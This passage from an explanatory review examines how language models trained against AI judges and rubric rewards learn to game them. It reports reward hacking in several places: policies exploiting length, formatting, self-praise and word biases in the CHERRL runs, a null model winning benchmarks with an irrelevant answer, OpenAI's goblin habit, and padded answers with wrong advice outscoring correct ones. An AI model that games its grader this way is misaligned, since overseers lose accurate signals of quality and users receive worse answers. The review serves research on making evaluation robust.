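Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, although their outputs are no better than that model's.

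Such a policy almost always behaves normally but very occasionally produces an output with a huge error. Under the power law in the table, an error above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to one in a thousand gains at least 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.02, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two outputs.

To test whether real scorers produce heavy-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the rewards looked light-tailed except in one ambiguous case. They also searched directly for strings with extreme rewards. Producing the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have required more than 13 units of KL and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Neither test rules out rarer strings with more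 extreme rewards.

An AI judge that scores from 0 to 10 cannot give a text an enormous score by mistake, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as one of the protections. But poor texts can still get a 10. Suppose one text in a hundred is excellent and earns a 10, while one in a thousand is poor and gets a 10 through some trick. About 9 percent of the top-scoring texts are then poor. Best-of-n will not raise the share above that, however large n gets. Training can, because the trick may be easier for the policy to learn than writing excellent texts.

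#### Errors that depend on quality

The results so far assume that the judge's errors have nothing to do with how good a text is. Under that assumption, extreme selection can at worst return quality to its starting level. Quality can fall below that level only if the judge makes larger or more frequent errors in favor of poor texts than in favor of good ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. If quality and error are jointly normal, the regression formula needs only an extra term for their covariance $c$. Each additional point of score then brings, on average,

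$$\frac{\text{var}(G) + c}{\text{var}(G) + \text{var}(E) + 2c}$$

points of quality. This is always positive if quality varies more than error does. It can be negative if the errors vary more and run against quality. With variances of 1 for quality and 4 for error, and a covariance of −1.5, every extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of quality. But nobody would use such a judge for long. With normal distributions the relationship is the same at every score, so a test on ordinary drafts would reveal that the judge prefers bad ones.

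Other forms of dependence are harder to notice. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge whose errors have no bias at any level of quality and no heavy tails. It rates very good and very bad texts perfectly, but makes random errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on ordinary texts within one standard deviation of the average. Its scores correlate with quality at about 0.5. Yet if Ana raises the bar from 1 to 3, the average quality of the texts above it falls from 0.74 to 0.34, because ordinary texts that were scored too high increasingly outnumber the excellent ones. At still higher bars, average quality recovers somewhat but never exceeds 1.

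In theory, the result can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the judge's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have the heaviest tails for the worst texts. As selection gets stronger, the expected quality of the chosen text falls without limit. They also simulated a content recommendation system that underestimates how addictive its recommendations are. Its measure of user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with real satisfaction. Out of 100,000 candidate settings, the one with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a real satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting would have reached 56,539.

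#### When strong selection stays useful

Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term "benign Goodhart" for cases in which the score stops being informative among the selected options while their average quality keeps rising. This happens when errors are normally distributed. Among the 100 highest-scoring drafts out of 10,000, the score is a poor guide to which is best, but as a group they are much better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if quality has a heavier tail than error, so that a few drafts are far better than all the others, the correlation between score and quality among the selected options approaches 1.

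Strong selection can work if the judge's large errors are rare compared with large differences in quality and don't favor poor texts. Choosing the best of a moderate number of outputs from an unchanged model often roughly meets these conditions. Training is riskier because it can move the model toward whatever outputs the judge overrates most.

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system as a formula, so nobody can know the tails of the error distribution or predict the breaking point. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

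They are right that prediction is difficult. At a bar of 2, the good text's advantage was 7 under normal errors and 8 under power-law errors, so Ana could not tell from a small pilot which kind she had. The evidence for the default is weaker. It consists mainly of theorems about a few families of distributions, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. A researcher who can't predict the breaking point may also notice it during a run if she has a good reference score.

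### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however one optimizes it. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the proxy and the true goal rank in opposite order:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

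Here $J$ is a policy's average reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because cleaning a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward is never worse for her than cleaning a set with a lower one. If she rewards it only for cleaning the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which she would prefer.

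The condition is much harder to meet for a language model, which produces different outputs with different probabilities, than for the robot, which either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose an excellent report is worth 2, a decent one 1 and a useless one 0, and the judge gives 1 point to excellent reports and nothing to the rest. The judge never ranks a worse report above a better one, but a model that writes one excellent report for every nine useless ones gets a higher average score (0.1) than a model that always writes decent reports (0), even though its average value is lower (0.2 compared with 1). Skalse and colleagues proved that if all such mixtures are possible, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does and those that give every policy the same score.

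In practice, every AI judge is hackable, and knowing this does little to predict how a particular run will go. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition does not account for how likely the optimization is to reach a bad policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to Goodhart's original idea of a regularity that collapses. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated under a base policy, and optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this definition, a run in which quality rises ten points above the base policy's and then falls by six counts as overoptimization but not reward hacking.

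### Measuring the overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurement of how quality changes as optimization pressure grows. It used reward models trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, rather than AI judges, as scorers.

Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model's scores only to track the results.

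They measured optimization by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n this has an exact formula. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score, and let $u$ be an output's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of $n$ has probability density $n u^{n-1}$, since any of the $n$ outputs could be the winner and the other $n-1$ must rank below it. The divergence is therefore

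$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. This gives 1.4 for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10 for the best of 60,000. KL grows slowly because each further unit requires nearly three times as many outputs.

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and the gold score set to zero at the start, two simple formulas fitted the results:

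$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization later reduces it. Gao and colleagues note that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

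To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero. The gold score is highest at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

where it reaches $\alpha^2/4\beta$. It is back at its starting value at twice that distance, $d = \alpha/\beta$. To take invented numbers, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or a KL of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 outputs. Losing the whole gain again would take $d = 4$, a KL of 16, and about 24 million outputs. For reinforcement learning, the same method puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

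Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated even higher than the sponge, so the gold standard was evidently fallible too.

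Proxy models that were larger or trained on more data allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. Larger policies started with higher gold scores and gained less from optimization, but their scores peaked at almost the same KL as those of smaller policies. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

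KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to damage it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Noise alone cannot explain the fall, because under the regression formula, quality rises with the proxy score when errors are independent and normal. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the optimized answers became less and less like the ones they had trained the proxy on. They mention that very long answers were a problem in other experiments they ran. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed rewards, which should produce no decline if errors are independent, so they think the answers with the largest errors also tended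 to be bad. The two explanations are compatible, because unfamiliar answers could be both hard for the proxy to score and poor in quality.

If unfamiliar outputs are the problem, training the proxy on fresh data should help. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, the effect of splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ equal stages and training a new proxy on the current policy's outputs before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add across stages, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. This gain offsets part of the later decline but does not reduce the effect of ordinary noise.

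The experiment has limits that matter for AI judges. It measured the gap between a small reward model and a larger one, not any gap between the larger one and what people want. Gao and colleagues also did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because they considered their models too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models. The basic shape has held up, however, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall with rubric scores.

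Errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm depending on which outputs they affect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small model with a handful of possible outputs and two proxies, each with a largest error of 0.9. One proxy overrates outputs that are rare at the start. Flexible optimization against it raised true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40, while a more restricted method ended at 0.60. The other proxy overrates an output that is already common. With this proxy, the restricted method lowered true reward to 0.04 on only a small budget, with a proxy score of 0.87.

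## Errors of the judge that optimization finds

Some of a judge's errors are systematic: it makes the same mistake whenever an output has a certain feature, such as bullet points or a confident tone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

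where $r_{\text{true}}$ is true quality, $B$ is the bias that comes with features of the output, and $\epsilon$ is noise that changes from call to call. Averaging repeated calls shrinks the noise but not the bias.

A policy can also learn a bias, whereas it can't learn luck. Suppose reinforcement learning maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. At the optimum, each output's probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. If a feature adds a bonus $b$ to the score and is otherwise unrelated to it, the share $p$ of outputs with that feature changes as follows:

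$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{b/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of about 148, and a feature that began in 1 percent of outputs ends up in 60 percent. Training increases the bias's effect on the average score from 0.005, which a test on ordinary outputs would hardly detect, to 0.3.

### Length, formatting, position and tone

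Length bias and formatting bias are tendencies to score an output higher than its content deserves because it is long or neatly laid out. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured both by giving five judges pairs of answers that should have tied. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or neater answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or neater answer.

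In the formatting test, the two answers in each pair had the same content, but one used markdown (code for headings, bold type and bullet points) and the other was plain prose. GPT-4o had a bias score of 0.10, Llama 3.3 had 0.40, Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.68, and two Gemini 2.5 models had 0.72 and 0.76. People may find markdown easier to read, so Soumik asked two annotators to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

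The effect of length varied more across judges. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama and both Gemini models tended to choose the padded one, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer.

Newer judges also reward length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after the researchers accounted for which model had written it. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since they can cover more. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, avoids much of that problem by comparing answers that human annotators called equally good. When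 the judge preferred one of two such answers, it picked the longer one 68.7 percent of the time.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. Soumik found almost none, with scores of at most 0.04. But in *PRIMEAPE*, judges favored the first answer for every criterion and language, and in 18.9 percent of English comparisons they chose whichever answer came first. The results may differ because Soumik paired identical answers, which a judge can easily recognize as a tie, while the answers in *PRIMEAPE* were different. Position bias is one of the less dangerous biases in training because a policy can't control where its output appears, and randomizing the order turns the bias into noise.

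A policy can control how confident its answers sound. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on factual questions with one right and one wrong answer, after rewriting the wrong answer to sound certain and the right one to sound hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99 percent of the time, and two open models did so about 93 percent of the time. Fabricated citations misled the judges more often. When the wrong answer included them, accuracy was 79 percent for Opus and about chance, 51 percent, for Gemma 4.

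Warning the judge about false authority raised those figures to 91 and 75 percent. Asking it to critique its own verdict helped less, because the critique often labeled a citation as fake but still labeled the verdict as unbiased. Across all seven biases that Yin and colleagues tested, however, self-critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias.

Formatting seems much less of a problem in Yin and colleagues' results than in Soumik's. A well-formatted wrong answer beat a plain right one in only 2 to 9 percent of cases. Yin and colleagues used newer judges, but they also tested whether formatting can outweigh a factual error, whereas Soumik tested whether it can decide between answers of equal quality. Soumik's test is closer to hill-climbing on open-ended work, where most candidates are of similar quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 types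 of bias and found even strong judges highly susceptible to several, so a stronger judge doesn't remove the problem.

### Do judges favor their own outputs?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a judge that writes the best answers should rank them first.

Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. For each answer, they subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the seven other judges. The judges did not see which model had written each answer, yet all eight placed their own answers closer to first than the others did. The average difference was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names reduced the average difference by only 0.09 places.

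The same data contain another sign that real quality cannot explain the result. On average, the judges ranked their own answers above 65 percent of the competing answers. If all eight rankings were correct, that average would be exactly 50 percent, because each comparison has one winner and one loser.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues offer a different explanation for self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognize the right answer, so it sometimes votes for its own mistake by chance. They therefore checked how often the judge voted for another model's equally wrong answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62 percent. Only 19 percentage points remained after they subtracted its votes for other models' wrong answers.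 For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 35.5 to 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, the judge's uncertainty about the right answer accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference.

To remove writing style from the comparison, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten then rated the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference vanished once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81 percent of their ratings for each criterion on two neighboring scores. But judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the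 prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of which model had made it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older and smaller models, and found that the larger ones kept more self-preference after the correction. Ansari and colleagues did not apply that correction, so uncertainty may have inflated their average. But uncertainty can hardly explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers above 89.5 percent of competitors, although the eight judges together ranked them first only 8.3 percent of the time. A judge that was guessing on hard questions would have scattered its own answers through the ranking. The preference remains when names are removed but disappears when the text is removed, so it probably comes from something in the writing, such as style or the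 kind of evidence a model uses. Nobody yet knows how the rankings compare with expert opinion, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers.

If a judge consistently overlooks the mistakes of its own model family, training a policy against it will reward those mistakes, whether the judge favors the family's style or has the same gaps in knowledge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that judges favored their own outputs even on criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. When an output failed a criterion, judges were in some cases more than 50 percent more likely to mark it as passing if it was their own. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate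 it.

A judge from an unrelated family may not be enough either, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favored models that behaved like them.

### Length control and content-free answers

Researchers have tried to subtract known biases from the score. An early case was AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to the model's answer being better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that one model's win rate was 22.9 percent when told to be concise and 64.3 percent when told to give as much detail as possible.

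They corrected for length by fitting a statistical model to the judge's past verdicts. It predicts the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\text{logistic}\left[(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right]$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The first term represents the general difference between the two models, and the last accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The middle term depends on the difference in length, $\Delta L$, divided by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and levels off for very large differences. After estimating the coefficients, they set the middle term to zero, which gives the win rate the model would have if its answers were the same length as the baseline's.

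With this correction, the same change of instructions moved the win rate only between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The correction also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction was incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), another model's corrected win rate still varied between 23 and 29 percent when only the requested length changed.

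*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported a more serious failure, which had little to do with length. A "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent. The correction could not prevent this because it removed only the effect of length. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another benchmark with an AI judge.

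*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that widely used judges still accepted content-free answers, though judges with special training rejected nearly all of them. Such training works against faults that somebody has already found. To learn which faults a policy finds by itself, researchers need a judge whose faults they know in advance.

### CHERRL: training against a known bias

Wang and colleagues built such a judge in CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. One model scores each output against a rubric. Another checks only whether the output has a chosen feature and returns $b = 1$ if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on the sum

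$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5 and the clean score ran from 0 to 1, so a mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.5 and the feature scores higher than an excellent one with 0.9 and no feature. The researchers tracked the clean score separately as the reference score. It is "clean" only in that they added no bonus, and the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, presumably has biases of its own. When two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 points in training, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

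The policy, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO separately on VerInstruct, a dataset for following instructions, and HealthBench, a dataset for medical advice. Four biases were tried on each dataset. The lexical bias rewarded certain words or phrases, the tone bias rewarded kind wishes, the self-praise bias rewarded praise for the answer within the answer itself, and the format bias rewarded a fixed structure.

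In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the biased score kept rising while the clean score leveled off or fell. The researchers dated the onset to the first step at which both the average gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The date is fairly precise for most runs, but for the format run it ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds.

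| Training data | Bonus for | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | nothing | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | tone | – | none | – |
| HealthBench | nothing | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
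| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | format | – | none | – |

The VerInstruct models were tested on IFBench, which measures instruction following, and the other models on HealthBench. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench.

#### How soon a policy finds a bias

Wang and colleagues call this property discoverability, and relate it to how often the rewarded feature occurs in good answers. Let $F$ mean that an output has the feature and $T$ that it succeeds at the task, with a clean score above 0.5. The odds ratio is

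$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(F \mid T)\,/\,[1 - P(F \mid T)]}{P(F \mid \neg T)\,/\,[1 - P(F \mid \neg T)]}$$

If 40 percent of successful outputs have the feature and 25 percent of failed ones do, the odds of having it are 2 to 3 among successes and 1 to 3 among failures, so the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the feature and success are unrelated, and a ratio below 1 means that the feature is more common in failures.

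The researchers calculated the ratio from the first 60 training steps. On both datasets, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. They suggest that when a feature often accompanies success, training for quality also makes the feature more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. Self-praise occurred mostly in poor answers, so rewards for quality discouraged it for hundreds of steps.

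Six runs with one small model are weak evidence for a general rule. The earliest onset, at step 68, was also so soon after the 60-step window that the bonus may already have influenced the ratio. But if the rule holds, policies should find length bias early, because thorough answers tend to be long.

In the two settings without hacking, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the biased and clean scores stayed close together throughout. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare in these settings, since few answers to a formatting instruction end with kind wishes and few answers to a complicated medical question follow a rigid template. This fits the odds equation at the start of this section, because very small odds can stay small even when multiplied by a large factor, and a policy receives no bonus for a feature it never produces. A run without hacking is therefore weak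 evidence that a judge is sound. Wang and colleagues expect that longer training would have led to hacking, but they didn't test this.

#### How fast the exploit spreads

Exploitability is how quickly the policy uses a bias after finding it. In five of the six runs, the share of outputs with the feature grew by at least 40 percent within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the format bias. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the words every time, the tone in 98.7 percent of attempts and self-praise in 95 percent, but the format in only 66 percent, so the policy still had to learn how to write in the rewarded format.

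The onset came earlier with a larger bonus. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, it came at step 133 with $\alpha = 0.3$, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. After the onset, the size of the bonus made little difference to how fast the format bias spread. At all three sizes, the bias took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of outputs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the format. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also contribute, since it removes some of the difference between a large bonus and a small one.

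#### What the policy lost

All six hacked models did worse on the benchmark for their own task than the model trained without a bonus. The self-praise model trained on medical questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 without the bias, and was worse than before any training. The medical models trained with the lexical and tone biases still scored slightly higher than the untrained model. The losses on IFBench are especially convincing because a program checks the answers, so the lower scores can't be due to bias in an AI grader.

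Scores from a different AI judge did not always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praise model from VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the self-praise model's learned habits also raised its score with that judge. A second AI judge used as a check can therefore share the first judge's errors.

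### OpenAI's goblins

Wang and colleagues chose which words to reward, but OpenAI did something similar by accident, as *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains. One of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, called Nerdy, was meant to be playful and enthusiastic about science. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded the model for outputs that suited this personality. OpenAI did not say whether an AI judge supplied the reward, but the scorer had a clear lexical bias and gave higher scores to metaphors with goblins and gremlins.

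The first signs came after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

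After mentions of creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, OpenAI checked where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without in 76.2 percent of the datasets in this audit.

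This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but a third of the mentions came from other responses, for which the model had never received that reward. OpenAI found in samples from training that mentions had increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded.

Reused training data probably spread the habit of mentioning goblins further. OpenAI takes some of its models' outputs from reinforcement learning and uses them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Some rewarded outputs that mentioned goblins became examples, and the next model learned to mention goblins more readily. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further habits, but found that most mentions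 of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

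No evaluation flagged the problem. The only score known to respond to the goblins was the Nerdy reward, which went up. OpenAI says that faults in a model usually show up as a falling evaluation score or a sudden jump in a training metric, and point to a specific change. The goblins increased gradually. A single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a grader who sees one answer at a time has no reason to mark it down. The problem was how often the word appeared across many answers, and OpenAI first counted it because a safety researcher had come across a few goblins and asked about them.

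## Rubrics that leave out part of what quality means

Researchers write rubrics partly to avoid rewarding things nobody would have chosen as criteria, such as mentioning goblins when the goal is a playful personality. A judge's own preferences can affect the score less when it only has to decide whether an answer names a warning sign than when it rates the whole answer from 1 to 10. But good qualities and faults that the rubric leaves out don't affect the policy's reward.

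### How a padded answer wins

A rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Suppose someone asks how to stop a nosebleed. One answer is short and correct: sit up, lean forward, pinch the soft part of the nose for ten to fifteen minutes, and get medical help if the bleeding won't stop. A second answer gives the same advice on pinching and getting help, and adds a page about causes and prevention. But it also wrongly advises tilting the head back, which lets blood run down the throat.

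| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to pinch the soft part of the nose | 5 | yes | yes |
| Says how long to pinch | 3 | yes | yes |
| Says when to get medical help | 4 | yes | yes |
| Mentions common causes | 2 | no | yes |
| Suggests ways to prevent nosebleeds | 2 | no | yes |
| Recommends a checkup if nosebleeds recur | 2 | no | yes |

The short answer scores 12 out of 18, or 0.67, and the padded one gets a perfect 1. No criterion covers head position, so the false advice does not lower the score.

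A penalty may be too small to change the outcome. If the rubric also has an item "gives wrong medical advice" with a weight of −4, the padded answer drops to 14 out of 18, or 0.78, and still wins. The penalty would have to be larger than 6, the number of points the padding earned.

Some researchers award points for avoiding a fault instead of subtracting points for committing it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

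$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise. The padded answer now scores 0.82 and the short one 0.73. For any one question, this formula differs from the earlier one only by a constant and a scale factor. GRPO removes both when it standardizes the scores within a group, so the choice makes no difference to training.

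### What rubrics improve

Despite this weakness, rubrics tend to train better models than a single overall score does. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 in one condition, and in others it used a rubric written for that question by a stronger model with access to a reference answer. The best rubric variant beat the 1-to-10 rating by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

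The HealthBench gain is less convincing than it looks because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the grader. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because that benchmark has fixed answers.

In a smaller experiment with HealthBench questions, showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it rubrics written without one. Training on the simple rating led to a score of 23.9 percent, compared with 31.7 percent with the reference answer and 32.0 percent with those rubrics. Rubrics written with a reference led to 35.9 percent, slightly more than the 34.8 percent from human-written rubrics.

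*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* also compared the two kinds of reward. On AlpacaEval, training raised a Qwen model's win rate from 30.0 percent to 42.2 percent with a single judge score and to 46.4 percent with human-written rubrics. When corrected for length, the win rates were 28.2 percent for the untrained model, 26.9 percent with the single score, and 28.0 percent with the rubrics, so neither reward improved on the untrained model.

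### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

A policy can exploit a rubric reward in two ways. It can write answers that the judge wrongly marks as meeting a criterion, or it can meet the criteria while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the reference score by applying the same rubrics to the same answers. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. The weak judge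 is also much cheaper, which is one reason researchers often choose such judges.

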